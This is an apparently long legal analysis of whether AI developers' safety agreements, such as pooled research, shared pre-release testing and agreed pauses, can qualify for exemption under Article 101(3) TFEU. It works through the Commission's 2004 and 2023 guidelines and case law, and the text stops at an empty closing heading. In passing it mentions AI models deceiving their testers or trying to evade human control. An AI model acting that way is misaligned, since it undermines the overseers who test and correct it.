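# Whether reduced catastrophic AI risk counts as an efficiency gain under Article 101(3) TFEU

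## The legal test and the AI agreements that raise the question

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) is the EU's main rule on agreements between companies. Its first paragraph prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and its third exempts those that meet four conditions. The first condition is that the agreement improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress. The European Commission, which enforces the rule together with national authorities, calls a benefit that meets this condition an "efficiency gain". Typical examples are cheaper manufacturing and a product that neither company could have built alone.

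A lower chance of an AI catastrophe is a less obvious example of an efficiency gain. If the leading AI developers agreed to hold back new models until they passed a common set of safety tests, customers would wait longer for those models. In return, everyone, including people who aren't customers, would face a lower risk that somebody uses a model to build a biological weapon or that a developer loses control of a model. The Treaty's wording leaves open whether this reduction in risk counts under the first condition.

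### The calls for coordination in 2026

Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & Antitrust*, examined how EU competition law would apply to fourteen proposed forms of cooperation between AI developers. Some of these were long-range ideas, but by 2026 developers and their staff were publicly asking for coordination.

On 28 July 2026 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives were among the signatories. The letter is a single sentence, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*. In it the signatories ask the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary, but they do not ask for relief from competition law.

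In September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that frontier AI companies in democratic countries coordinate on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He conceded that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support". Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Amodei wanted the US government to grant a narrow antitrust waiver so that competitors could discuss safety.

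Amodei's November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), listed five principles for a frontier AI law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing. None of the five is about competition law, but they are relevant to it because rivals would have much less to agree among themselves if a statute set the pace.

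The legal risk had become concrete by then, at least in the United States. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would not wait for an antitrust exemption. A day later, OpenAI's policy chief said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California, alleging an unlawful agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, noted that the plaintiffs built their case almost entirely on public statements and do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. AI companies also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, which the Trump administration dismissed as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

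The politics looked more favourable in Europe, where Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called for pacing frontier models (Euronews, *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models*, 2026). But her call does not exempt an agreement between developers, which must still satisfy Article 101.

### What Article 101(1) prohibits

Article 101(1) prohibits coordination between companies if it could influence trade between the EU's Member States and if its "object or effect" is to prevent, restrict or distort competition in the internal market. It covers agreements between companies, decisions by their associations, and "concerted practices", meaning coordination that falls short of a formal agreement.

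The words "object or effect" mean that an agreement can break the rule in two ways. Restrictions by object, such as price-fixing between rivals, are harmful enough by nature that an authority need not prove their effects. For any other agreement, the authority has to show how it affects, or is likely to affect, competition in the relevant market, meaning the products and area in which the companies compete.

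Article 101(1) also gives examples of prohibited conduct, including agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". An agreement between rivals to develop their models more slowly is very close to that description. Such an agreement could still be lawful, because the Article 101(3) exemption exists for agreements that the prohibition catches. But the similarity suggests that developers should not count on falling outside Article 101(1) and may need the exemption.

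Article 101 can apply to US developers because its reach depends on where an agreement affects competition and trade, not on where the companies are based. Hua and Belfield note that it can cover a foreign company with activities or customers in the EU. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, and private damages claims can exceed the fine. A prohibited agreement that does not qualify for exemption is also void, so the parties could not enforce their safety promises against each other in court.

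### The exemption in Article 101(3)

An agreement that Article 101(1) catches is lawful all the same if it meets four conditions:

1. It improves how companies make or distribute goods, or it promotes technical or economic progress.
2. It allows consumers a fair share of the resulting benefit.
3. It imposes no restriction that is not indispensable to reaching those objectives.
4. It does not let the companies eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products in question.

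The conditions are cumulative, so an agreement that fails one of them is not exempt, however well it meets the others. The companies claiming the exemption bear the burden of proof, so the developers would have to show that their agreement reduces risk.

The second and third conditions depend on the first, because consumers must receive a share of a benefit that the law recognises, and the restriction must be indispensable to achieving that benefit. If reduced catastrophic risk is not an efficiency gain, the assessment ends before anyone asks whether the developers could have reduced the risk separately, or whether a race between them made that impossible.

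Until May 2004, companies notified their agreements to the Commission, which alone could grant exemptions. Since Regulation 1/2003 took effect that month, companies have had to assess their own agreements, and national authorities and courts apply Article 101(3) alongside the Commission. Constantin concludes that Europe "has no waiver to grant". That is correct about procedure, since the Commission no longer grants individual exemptions, but the exemption still applies directly to any agreement that qualifies. Companies facing a novel question can ask the Commission for informal guidance, though a guidance letter would not bind a national court.

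A developer's lawyers therefore have to predict how someone else will later interpret "progress", and the Treaty offers little guidance. According to Brook's *Struggling with Article 101(3) TFEU* (2019), the drafters modelled the wording on a French price ordinance of 30 June 1945. The ordinance used the vocabulary of postwar industrial reorganisation, exempting agreements that "ensure further economic progress by means of rationalization and specialization". The drafters dropped the reference to rationalisation and specialisation, kept "economic progress", added "technical" progress and defined neither. Brook reports that the negotiators of the 1957 Treaty of Rome did not debate which benefits the clause should cover, because they preferred consensus to clarity and left the question to the enforcers.

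The open wording does not limit progress to lower prices, and safer technology is surely "technical progress" in the ordinary sense of the words. But that ordinary sense would also cover almost any worthy cause, and exempting agreements on such a broad basis would leave little prohibited.

### Three kinds of safety agreement

"AI safety cooperation" covers arrangements that have little in common legally. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) lists joint testing, incident sharing, exchange of safety methods, pooled computing power, technical standards and developmental pauses. The paper is about US law, but the list is also relevant to EU law. For the first condition, these arrangements fall into three types of agreement.

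**Pooled safety research.** Developers share staff, computing power or results to study problems such as how to detect a model that deceives its testers, while still competing over the models themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic did this on a modest scale in 2025 with a joint evaluation exercise on publicly released models. Felstead suspects that fear of regulators may have kept unreleased models out of the exercise. The main competition concern is that the companies could also learn other things about each other, such as release dates or the capabilities of the next model. The claimed benefit is new knowledge, so this is the easiest of the three types of agreement to describe as technical progress.

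Under a **shared pre-release testing standard**, developers agree on a set of tests and promise not to release a model that fails. The tests might measure whether a model helps users make biological weapons or tries to evade human control, and developers might let outside evaluators check the results. Each company still decides what to build, how to make it safe and what to charge. But companies can no longer compete by testing less to release sooner, and the agreement could shut out a smaller rival that cannot afford the tests. The models that reach the market should be less dangerous, though how much less depends on whether the tests detect the dangers they target, which the developers would have to prove.

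In **an agreed delay**, developers promise to stop or slow certain work for a fixed period or until they meet a safety condition. In one version, a company that finds a dangerous capability tells its competitors, and all of them halt similar work until they have dealt with the risk. Felstead thinks such a pause could be the most useful safety measure, but that US courts could readily treat it as a restriction of output, one of the classic forms of illegal agreement. The same difficulty arises in the EU, and it is worse there because Article 101(1) gives limiting "technical development" as an example of a prohibited agreement. A delay gives developers time, but does not by itself produce a better model or a new safety technique. Amodei's case for pacing depends on what developers would do with that time, and a company relying on Article 101(3) would need to show that the developers had committed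 to doing it.

Real proposals mix the three. Amodei wanted both common standards and limits on pace, and a testing standard causes a delay whenever a model fails the test. The distinction is still useful because the link between what the companies give up and what the public gains differs in each case.

### Three categories of benefit

In a 2010 paper, the Office of Fair Trading, then the UK's competition authority, drew on a round table of experts to sort possible benefits under Article 101(3) into three categories. Brook uses the same categories to classify decades of decisions.

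*Direct economic benefits* are lower costs or better quality for users of the product the agreement covers, and *indirect economic benefits* are the same gains in another market. *Non-economic benefits* have no direct connection to the product's characteristics, such as cultural interests, financial stability, and environmental gains that buyers in the relevant market do not themselves value.

In the paper's illustration, as Brook retells it, manufacturers of the paper used to print journals agree to combine production, set a minimum price and switch to greener methods. Larger-scale production may make paper cheaper, which is a direct economic benefit to its buyers. Cheaper paper may in turn make journals cheaper and attract more subscribers, so that advertisers reach more readers for their money. This economic benefit is indirect because it arises in the advertising market. Greener production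 may also mean fewer felled trees and less pollution, which is a non-economic benefit to society as a whole.

The illustration shows only how to classify benefits, not that the agreement is lawful. The manufacturers would still have to explain why greener paper requires a minimum price, and they would probably fail.

Safer AI yields benefits in all three categories. A bank that buys access to a model gains directly if outsiders can no longer make the model leak customer records. A hospital that has never bought an AI product gains indirectly if better safeguards reduce AI-assisted attacks and the amount it spends on network security. A lower probability of an engineered pandemic benefits everyone, whatever they buy, and this benefit looks non-economic.

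The lines between the categories are not sharp. Brook describes them as points on a scale of remoteness: the further a benefit lies from the product's users, the less tangible it becomes and the more it resembles a non-economic one. Catastrophic AI risk fits this scale badly. The bank's employees would suffer in the pandemic along with everybody else, so the product's users would benefit from avoiding it, though not because they use the product. A pandemic would also do enormous economic damage, so "non-economic" is a strange label for the benefit of avoiding one. The label describes how the benefit relates to the product, not how much it is worth.

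Brook observes that the wording of Article 101(3) does not settle whether benefits to future generations can make up for harm to competition now. This is a difficulty for pacing AI, because much of the case for it concerns systems that do not exist yet.

### Three readings of the first condition

The *narrow reading* counts only economic benefits, normally those within the relevant market. This is close to the Commission's position in its 2004 Guidelines on Article 101(3). The bank's better-protected records would count, but a lower risk of catastrophe would count only to the extent that the developers can show it makes their product cheaper or better for its users.

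The *market-linked reading* also accepts non-economic benefits, provided they have tangible good effects on the relevant market or one closely connected to it. Developers might argue that preventing a serious AI disaster protects the market, because a disaster would destroy public trust and, with it, demand. They would need evidence of that connection, and the general point that catastrophes are bad for markets would not be enough.

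On the *broad reading*, benefits to society count in their own right if they serve Treaty objectives. Supporters can cite the Court of Justice's 1977 judgment in *Metro*, which treated stable employment as relevant to an exemption. Developers could rely on the lower risk of a pandemic or of humans losing control of AI, without showing that it gives customers something they would pay for. They would still have to connect the lower risk to a Treaty objective, such as protecting public health, because the Treaties do not mention AI.

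## What the Commission's guidelines accept and exclude

The European Commission is probably the strictest reader likely to examine a safety agreement, so a lawyer defending one should start with the Commission's view. Its *Guidelines on the application of Article 81(3) of the Treaty* (2004), which use the old number for Article 101(3), are still the main statement of that view.

In paragraph 33, the Commission starts from the purpose of competition law, which is to protect competition as a means of raising consumer welfare and using resources efficiently. An agreement that restricts competition can still serve that purpose if it makes a product cheaper, improves it or creates a new one. Customers lose some competition between suppliers but get the kind of benefit it would have given them. Preventing a pandemic is hard to fit into this scheme because it is not something a developer sells or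 a customer chooses over a competitor's offer.

### What the 2004 Guidelines count as an efficiency gain

In paragraph 59 of the 2004 Guidelines, the Commission treats the terms of the first condition as overlapping labels for "all objective economic efficiencies", which it divides into cost efficiencies and qualitative efficiencies. The word "economic" matters because the Treaty refers to technical *or* economic progress. A purely technical advance would therefore seem to satisfy the Treaty's text, but it would not satisfy paragraph 59.

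Companies may achieve cost efficiencies, the familiar kind, by developing a cheaper production method, combining technologies with complementary strengths, or spreading a fixed cost over more output. The Commission's example of a fixed cost is a truck, which costs about the same to run whether it is full or nearly empty. Similarly, a suite of safety tests costs roughly the same to build whether one developer uses it or five do.

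Qualitative efficiencies are new or better products, including safer ones. In paragraph 70, two companies form a joint venture to develop a tyre made of separate cells. A puncture in one cell leaves the others intact, so the tyre doesn't collapse and the driver doesn't need a spare. The Commission accepts both as objective benefits. In paragraph 89, it imagines an agreement that brings a much safer tyre to market three years early but lets the two manufacturers raise prices by 5%. It thinks the safer tyre probably outweighs the price rise. The Commission doesn't mention that safer tyres also protect people in other cars, and its argument needs only the driver's own safety. The agreement also gives customers the safer tyre sooner, whereas an agreed delay makes AI customers wait.

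The benefit must be objective, so the companies' own opinion of its worth doesn't count. Savings that come merely from market power don't count either. Companies that fix prices sell less, so they spend less on production, but that saving creates no value for anyone else. Developers that agreed to stop training large models for six months would save a great deal on computing, but under paragraph 49 they could not claim that saving as an efficiency gain.

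The Commission also wants a direct link between the agreement and the benefit. In paragraph 54 it rejects as too remote the argument that an agreement eventually helps consumers by raising profits that pay for research. An agreed delay that doesn't oblige the developers to use the time for safety work has the same weakness. Pooled safety research has a much better chance, because the research is what the companies agree to do. It also fits paragraph 60, where the Commission explains that efficiencies generally come from companies combining their assets, which they don't do when they only agree to a delay.

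Paragraph 51 also requires companies to substantiate the benefit they claim, so that a decision-maker can verify its nature, its link to the agreement, its likelihood and size, and how and when it will arise. Companies claiming a cost saving must calculate or estimate it. For other benefits, paragraph 57 requires a detailed explanation of why they are objective economic benefits. This helps safety claims a little, since nobody can calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe the way they would a cost saving. But the developers would still have to show the benefit's likelihood and size, and the Commission rejects unsubstantiated claims.

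Any type of agreement can in principle be exempted, but the Commission expects severe restrictions not to qualify. It writes in paragraph 46 that they generally produce no objective economic benefit, and it classes output limits between competitors as restrictions by object.

In paragraph 47, the Commission rejects any claim that companies may restrict competition to secure fair conditions of competition, because securing those conditions is the legislator's job. It would therefore reject, as it stands, an AI developer's argument that it tests carefully and needs a common rule to stop rivals that don't from undercutting it. The developer would have to rely on the reduction in risk itself.

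Elsewhere in the notice, the Commission does accept danger as a reason for a restriction, though outside the exemption. Under paragraph 18, a ban on distributors selling to certain categories of end user may fall outside Article 101(1) if the product's dangerous nature makes the ban objectively necessary for safety or health. A developer could cite this if it forbade resellers to supply a model with dangerous biological capabilities to unverified customers. The paragraph is less useful to rivals who make promises to each other, because its example concerns a supplier's terms for its own distributors.

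### Benefits that arise outside the market

Under paragraph 43 of the 2004 Guidelines, the Commission in principle weighs benefits and harm within each relevant market. Gains for consumers in one market, even if genuine, do not normally offset losses for consumers in an unrelated one. The Commission makes an exception for related markets if the consumers who lose and those who gain are substantially the same.

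The Commission supports the exception with a 2002 shipping judgment, *Compagnie Générale Maritime*. The companies had restricted competition in inland transport and claimed benefits in sea transport. The Court of First Instance (now the General Court) held that Article 81(3) does not tie benefits to a specific market. The Commission interprets the judgment cautiously in a footnote, stressing that the same shippers needed both services.

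Companies that buy access to AI models may also buy insurance against cyberattacks. If a testing standard delayed models but made attacks rarer and premiums lower, the developers could argue that the lower premiums compensated customers for the delay. They would have to show that the two markets are related and that largely the same customers buy in both. A hospital that bought insurance but used no AI model would not count among those shared customers.

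The Commission derives this limit partly from the second condition, that consumers receive a fair share of the benefit. A benefit outside the market may therefore count as an efficiency gain under the first condition but fail the second. Developers should address the two conditions separately, because evidence that satisfies one may not satisfy the other.

### The two ways to read paragraph 42

The Treaties have many aims besides competition. The Commission addresses them in one sentence of paragraph 42, under which the goals of other Treaty provisions count "to the extent that they can be subsumed under the four conditions" of Article 101(3). Much of the argument about AI safety depends on what "subsumed" means.

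It may describe a filter, under which a benefit counts only if it is already an economic efficiency of the kind described in paragraphs 33 and 59, whether or not it also serves another Treaty goal. A greener factory counts if it is cheaper to run or makes a better product. This is the narrow reading, and under it a developer gains nothing by adding that its agreement protects public health.

Alternatively, the sentence may mean that other Treaty goals help to interpret the conditions, including what counts as "improving production" or "technical progress". A benefit would then qualify if it fell within those words. Developers could argue that a method for stopping models from helping to design a pathogen is technical progress, and that EU law should value it because the Treaty includes public health goals.

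The rest of the 2004 Guidelines refers almost throughout to economic benefits, which supports the narrower interpretation that only such benefits count. But the Commission's footnote to the disputed sentence cites *Metro*, the judgment on stable employment, and stable employment is not a cheaper or better product for the customer. The Commission probably meant the narrower interpretation, although the wider one fits *Metro* better.

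The Commission also says in paragraph 42 that the four conditions are exhaustive, which helps the developers. Once an agreement meets all four, nobody may add a fifth. An authority could not, for example, refuse an exemption because the agreement was inconvenient for European industrial policy.

### Why the Commission became stricter

Brook found that the Commission did not limit the types of benefit it would consider while it alone could grant exemptions, but that it argued for counting only narrow economic efficiencies after it lost that exclusive power in May 2004.

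The reasoning goes back to the Commission's 1999 White Paper on modernising the competition rules, in which the Commission proposed giving up its monopoly on granting exemptions. The White Paper described the exemption as a framework for assessing agreements economically, not as a way to set aside the competition rules for political reasons. While the Commission made every decision, it could give weight to jobs or the environment and apply the same policy everywhere. Once national authorities and courts could also apply Article 101(3), each could interpret "progress" according to its own country's politics. Brook explains the 2004 guidelines partly as an attempt to limit that influence.

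A government with a favoured national AI developer might welcome an agreement that slowed that developer's competitors, and its competition authority might accept the safety argument too readily. A test limited to economic benefits leaves less room for such favouritism, but it also excludes safety arguments made in good faith.

Claus-Dieter Ehlermann, a former head of the Commission's competition department, objected in 2000 that completely excluding non-competition aims would contradict the Treaty and the case law. The objection is strong because the Treaty already required the EU to integrate environmental protection into its other policies, as Article 11 TFEU does today, and *Metro* had already been decided. The Commission cannot override either by publishing a notice. Paragraph 42 may well have been its compromise, since it leaves other Treaty goals some role but doesn't give them a separate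 route to exemption.

### The broader language of 2023

Nineteen years later the Commission described the first condition much more generously. Its *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101 of the Treaty* (the 2023 Horizontal Guidelines) cover agreements between competitors and include a chapter on sustainability agreements.

In section 9.4.1 of that chapter, the Commission writes that efficiencies are "understood in broad terms" and that a wide range of sustainability benefits can qualify. Its examples include less polluting technology, more resilient infrastructure and fewer supply disruptions. In discussing an agreement that reduces water contamination, it treats the reduction as the claimed efficiency. Cleaner water need not make a product work better for its buyer, so if the reduction counts, the filter interpretation of paragraph 42 looks too strict, at least for sustainability.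 The Commission doesn't present this as a change of position, and it still refers readers to the 2004 text for details.

The Commission did not relax the standard of proof. The benefits must be objective, concrete and verifiable, and companies that claim to reduce contamination must explain exactly how the agreement does so and estimate by how much. For AI developers, a general statement that testing makes models safer would not be enough. They would need to identify the dangerous capability, show that the tests detect it and estimate how much harm the agreement prevents.

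The main limit is now the second condition, which requires a sustainability benefit to reach the consumers of the product and at least make up for the harm they suffer. The Commission accepts "collective benefits", which go to a wider part of society, if those consumers substantially overlap with the beneficiaries or form part of them. For example, drivers who buy cleaner fuel also breathe the cleaner air. People who buy clothes made of sustainable cotton probably live far from the fields that receive less fertiliser, so that benefit counts only as far as they are willing to pay for it.

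A lower risk of a pandemic looks more like the clean air example, because an AI model's users would be among the people it protects. But the Commission adds in a footnote that a substantial overlap is less likely when a benefit is spread across a large section of society, and few benefits are spread more widely than this one. The Commission also counts only the consumers' share of the benefit. If a model's users were a tenth of the people protected, and the benefit were evenly spread, nine-tenths of it would not count.

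The rules on evidence are slightly less strict. The European Commission acknowledges that it has little experience measuring collective benefits. When the data don't allow a quantitative analysis, it will consider other evidence of a clear and more than marginal benefit to consumers in the relevant market, and it gives particular value to reports by public authorities and recognised academic organisations. A report from a government testing institute would therefore probably help developers more than their own risk estimates.

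One of the chapter's worked examples is close to a pre-release testing standard. All producers of washing machines agree to drop the three least efficient categories, which make up about 35% of sales. Buyers who would have chosen those models pay at least €40 to €70 more. The Commission concludes that the agreement satisfies Article 101(3), as it did in the real CECED case. The average buyer recoups the higher price through lower electricity and water bills, but an AI customer who waits for a safer model has no such savings.

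The chapter also makes paragraph 47 less of an obstacle. The Commission lists levelling the playing field between producers under different regulatory requirements as a possible benefit of sustainability standards. It also accepts that companies may need an agreement to overcome a "first mover disadvantage", where one company pays to promote a sustainable product and its rivals profit from the demand this creates. The careful AI developer's problem is a bit different, because it loses customers to rivals who release sooner, but in both cases competition puts the first company to act on sustainability or safety at a disadvantage.

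The guidelines offer much less support for an agreed delay. Agreements that limit the participants' output of the products concerned do not qualify as sustainability standards, and a standard that disguises a limit on output or innovation is a restriction by object. Developers would have to show that the delay was not merely a limit on innovation presented as a safety measure.

### Whether AI safety is "sustainability"

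Developers could use the sustainability chapter directly only if their agreement pursued a sustainability objective. The European Commission defines sustainable development as society's ability to use today's resources without compromising future generations' ability to meet their own needs. The definition covers economic, environmental and social development, and the Commission's list of objectives includes addressing climate change, upholding human rights, and promoting resilient infrastructure, healthy food and animal welfare. The list is expressly non-exhaustive, but AI safety isn't on it.

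The developers' best argument is that an engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of control over AI would compromise future generations' ability to meet their needs more thoroughly than most kinds of pollution would. Galli and Santoni (2026), in *Green Rules, Fragmented Fields*, trace the definition of sustainable development to the Brundtland Report, which a United Nations commission published in 1987, and describe health, safety and peace as part of the concept's economic dimension. Reduced AI risk also has the two features that they say make sustainability benefits hard to assess: the benefits lie in the future, and the beneficiaries are difficult to identify.

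However, the Commission's definition starts with the consumption and use of resources, and most of its examples concern how companies make things, what goes into them and how people consume them. Somebody who misuses a model to attack a hospital isn't overusing a resource in any ordinary sense. And if every serious danger to the future were a sustainability problem, the chapter would also cover agreements about weapons or asteroid defence, which the Commission surely did not intend.

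The argument is strongest for agreements that protect infrastructure from AI-assisted attacks, because resilient infrastructure is on the list. It is weaker for biological misuse and weakest for loss of control, where the developers would have to rely on future generations alone. The sustainability label has limited importance, however, because the Commission does not treat sustainability agreements as a separate legal category, and they must meet the same four conditions as any other agreement. If cleaner water can be an efficiency gain under those conditions, developers can argue that a lower risk of a pandemic can be one too.

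### What the new merger guidelines add

In merger control, a separate regime, the Commission also has to decide which benefits can make up for lost competition. On 7 December 2026 it adopted new guidelines for mergers notified after 1 January 2027. According to EUbusiness' *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities* (2026), the Commission recognises sustainability and resilience as important competitive factors in the guidelines and gives guidance on innovation benefits that take longer to appear. EUbusiness does not list AI safety among the key elements.

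Law firms' comments on the April 2026 draft suggest how to understand those words. Cleary Gottlieb's *New Draft EC Merger Guidelines* lists security as a consumer benefit alongside resilience and sustainability, which may help the case for AI safety. However, Houthoff's *Unpacking the EU's Draft Revised Merger Guidelines* describes resilience as including security *of supply*, meaning that customers can rely on continuing to get the product, which is different from protection from a bioweapon. Linklaters' *The proposed refresh of EU merger control* adds that the draft counted resilience and sustainability only to the extent that they were relevant to the competitive process.

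In the draft, however, the Commission claimed some discretion in weighing non-price factors that reflect objectives recognised in the Treaties, as Slaughter and May noted. Developers could cite this by analogy, although the benefits still had to reach the consumers whom the merger would harm. The analogy may not help them much. Under the old framework, the Commission had never formally approved a merger on the ground that efficiencies outweighed a significant harm it had identified, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Merging for Competitiveness*.

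### Who has to follow the guidelines

The Commission's interpretation is influential but not the law. The Commission acknowledges in paragraph 4 of the 2004 Guidelines that they do not bind national courts and authorities, and in paragraph 7 it defers to the EU courts' case law, including future judgments.

In *Expedia* (2012), the Court of Justice confirmed that a similar Commission notice, on agreements of minor importance, does not bind national competition authorities or courts. The French authority had taken action over a joint venture between the travel company Expedia and the railway operator SNCF, and Expedia relied on the notice's market-share thresholds. The Court held that national authorities and courts may take the thresholds into account but do not have to. The Commission, however, limits its own discretion by publishing such a notice and cannot depart from it without good reason.

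Developers whose safety agreement satisfied the Commission's 2023 guidelines would have a strong defence if the Commission brought the case. But national authorities carry out almost 90% of investigations under the EU competition rules, according to Brook, and some have taken a broader view of benefits than the Commission. Other authorities, or a national judge hearing a customer's claim for damages, might take a narrower view.

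The EU courts may also be less receptive to sustainability than the Commission. Galli and Santoni cite a review of 4,048 judgments, opinions, Commission decisions and speeches from 1960 to 2022. Where sustainability was relevant, the Commission endorsed it as a goal of competition law in 83% of its decisions, and the EU courts did so in 29% of theirs. A developer who relies on the broad language of the 2023 guidelines therefore needs support in the case law as well.

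## Presenting lower risk as a better product, a lower cost or technical progress

A developer should still try the narrow reading before turning to the case law, because an argument that satisfies it should also satisfy broader readings. To do so, the developer would describe lower catastrophic AI risk in the Commission's terms, as a better product, a lower cost or a technical advance. It could point to a safer product, cheaper testing, fewer accidents and lawsuits, or new safety methods. All four are real benefits, but the ones that are easiest to prove are the least related to catastrophic risk.

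### A safer product as higher quality

The most natural claim is that the agreement makes AI models safer and that a safer model is a better product. Hua and Belfield make this claim about OpenAI's "Assist Clause", a promise in its 2018 charter to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. If the clause led to joint research between two rivals, Hua and Belfield think the efficiency gain would be a more rigorously tested system, safer or more ethical than consumers would otherwise have got.

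Hua and Belfield compare this to an example in the Commission's earlier guidelines on agreements between competitors, which were replaced in 2023. In the example, two engineering companies pool their research on a car component that cuts fuel consumption and therefore carbon dioxide emissions, and the Commission expects the fuel savings to outweigh the lost competition. Hua and Belfield also say that mutual monitoring, in which developers inspect each other's work, meets the first condition because it should improve safety. They cite *Asahi/Saint-Gobain*, a 1994 decision in which the Commission accepted a joint venture for a new car glass that would make driving safer and save fuel because it was lighter.

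In both examples the buyer benefits, as a hospital does if testing stops its AI model from recommending the wrong dose of a drug. But a model that refuses to help design a pathogen is no more useful to the hospital, because the hospital would not ask for that help. Some buyers may find the model worse, because safeguards that block dangerous biology questions can also block a vaccine researcher's legitimate ones. Under the narrow reading, protecting outsiders counts as improving the product only if buyers care about it.

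This formulation best suits a shared pre-release testing standard. A test reduces risk only if the developer responds to a failure by fixing the fault or withholding the model, and the standard improves nothing if every model would have passed without it. The most useful evidence would be a record of models that developers repaired after they failed the tests.

A testing standard can also improve quality by making products easier to compare. Hua and Belfield give the example of privacy-preserving machine learning, where a common measure lets companies compete on privacy and gives them a reason to innovate. If developers published their safety results in a common format, buyers could choose the safer model. Because this benefit comes from more competition, it is unusually easy to defend. It would disappear if developers agreed on a pass mark and kept their scores confidential.

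An agreed delay is hard to describe as higher quality. Hua and Belfield consider industry norms under which developers withhold dangerous research or products altogether. They think preventing misuse should satisfy the first condition in principle, because the Commission generally regards standards that raise safety as good for consumers. But they admit the benefits are less tangible and measurable than longer battery life in fire alarms or lower emissions from cars. Even their claim that it satisfies the condition in principle seems generous under the narrow reading, because withholding a model doesn't give customers a better one.

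### Pooled testing as a cost saving

Because safety gains are hard to prove, Hua and Belfield suggest relying on the ordinary cost efficiencies that cooperation would produce incidentally, which are easier to quantify.

Suppose five developers each spend €40 million a year on tests for biological misuse, or €200 million in total. If they instead build one set of tests together for €70 million, and each spends another €5 million running it on its own models, the total falls to €95 million. This is a saving of €105 million that an accountant can check.

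The European Commission recognises several savings of this kind in its 2004 Guidelines. Staff may work faster as they gain experience, and the same people and facilities may serve several purposes. For example, a secure laboratory built for biological tests may also handle chemical ones. Under paragraph 53, the Commission also counts wider effects within the relevant market, such as lower costs across the industry. If the five developers let smaller rivals use the tests for free, they could claim those rivals' savings too.

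This formulation suits pooled safety research, and a testing standard if the developers build the tests together. It does nothing for an agreed delay.

The saving has to come from sharing the work rather than from doing less of it. Developers that used to compete on safety might agree on a common minimum and then cut their testing budgets to match. Their costs would fall, but only because competition had weakened. In paragraph 49 the Commission refuses to count a similar saving, lower marketing spending after companies stop competing.

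The cheapest arrangement may not be the safest. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that joint testing avoids blind spots unique to individual labs. That is plausible if each lab contributes its own methods, but if five developers replace their own tests with a single shared set, they all acquire its blind spots.

The larger problem is that the €105 million saving is unrelated to catastrophic risk, so a lawyer could use it to satisfy the first condition without mentioning the reason for the agreement. The saving may be enough for joint research that barely restricts competition. But under the fair-share condition, the Commission expects more restrictive agreements to bring consumers larger benefits, and a saving of this size could hardly justify holding back an entire industry's models. Hua and Belfield's advice is good for a company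 that wants its research project approved, but it leaves open whether lower catastrophic risk counts as an efficiency gain.

### Avoided accidents and lawsuits as a cost saving

Hua and Belfield mention in one sentence that cooperation could reduce the cost of the consumer harm or litigation that a harmful race would cause. Of the two cost arguments, this one is more closely related to catastrophic risk. Developers whose models cause fewer accidents should pay less in compensation, legal fees and insurance. An insurer's offer of a lower premium would be good evidence of lower risk, because the insurer loses money if it underestimates the risk.

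The argument that lower risk is a better product, a lower cost or technical progress applies to a testing standard, but it applies to an agreed delay only if the developers use the time to remove faults that would have caused accidents.

Developers' legal bills could fall without any reduction in harm. Judges might accept compliance with the industry's standard as proof that a developer took reasonable care. Developers would then pay less compensation even if just as many people were hurt, and victims would bear the cost instead. To claim an efficiency gain, developers would have to show that accidents had become rarer or less serious.

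The argument also covers a smaller share of the benefit as the catastrophe gets bigger, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns. Suppose a catastrophe would cost €10 trillion, and an agreement lowers its annual probability by 1 in 10,000. The expected loss to the world falls by €1 billion a year. If the developer responsible could pay at most €500 billion, its own expected liability falls by only €50 million a year, so 95% of the benefit is not a saving to the developer. If a loss of control killed everyone, there would be no lawsuits at all, so avoided liability could not measure the benefit of preventing it.

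### Safety methods as technical progress

The fourth formulation uses the Treaty's words. The R&D block exemption, an EU regulation, exempts some joint research without an individual assessment if the companies meet its terms. Felstead quotes its recitals, according to which joint research is most likely to promote "technical and economic progress" when the parties contribute complementary skills, assets or activities.

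Pooled safety research can fit that description closely. One developer might have a tool for examining a model's internal computations, and another a large collection of cases in which models deceived their testers. Together they could build a deception detector that neither could build alone. Hua and Belfield also think the link to better safety is easier to show when companies combine complementary resources.

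Since the Commission counts only economic efficiencies, the developers would still have to explain why the detector qualifies as one. They could rely on the recitals, which treat improved processes and quicker launches as benefits to consumers. A reliable detector could shorten the checks a model needs before release, so customers would get it sooner. This is a conventional benefit, but it conflicts with the aim of anyone who supports the agreement in order to slow AI down. The developers could add that they will license the detector to others, since the Commission accepts faster spread of new technology as a benefit.

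Uncertainty about whether research will succeed, or when it will solve deception by AI models, does not by itself rule out an efficiency gain. In the Commission's example of a safer tyre, the two companies plan to produce the tyre together only if its development succeeds.

An agreed delay needs further justification. In an appendix on ways to carry out the Assist Clause, Hua and Belfield argue that a company that moves its researchers to safety work may produce gains to weigh against the lost competition. If it instead dismisses them or puts them on leave, there is no direct benefit of that kind, and it must rely on a vaguer claim about safer development. They add that the gains must concern the same product market, so progress on an unrelated product would not help.

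Even if a pause obliges developers to move staff and computing power to safety research, a judge might ask why the lower risk should be attributed to the pause and not to the research. The developers would have to show that model development was using staff and computing power that safety research needed. Felstead suggests that this can happen, listing shared computing as a way to stop labs from giving safety lower priority when resources are short.

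### Whether averting a loss is an improvement

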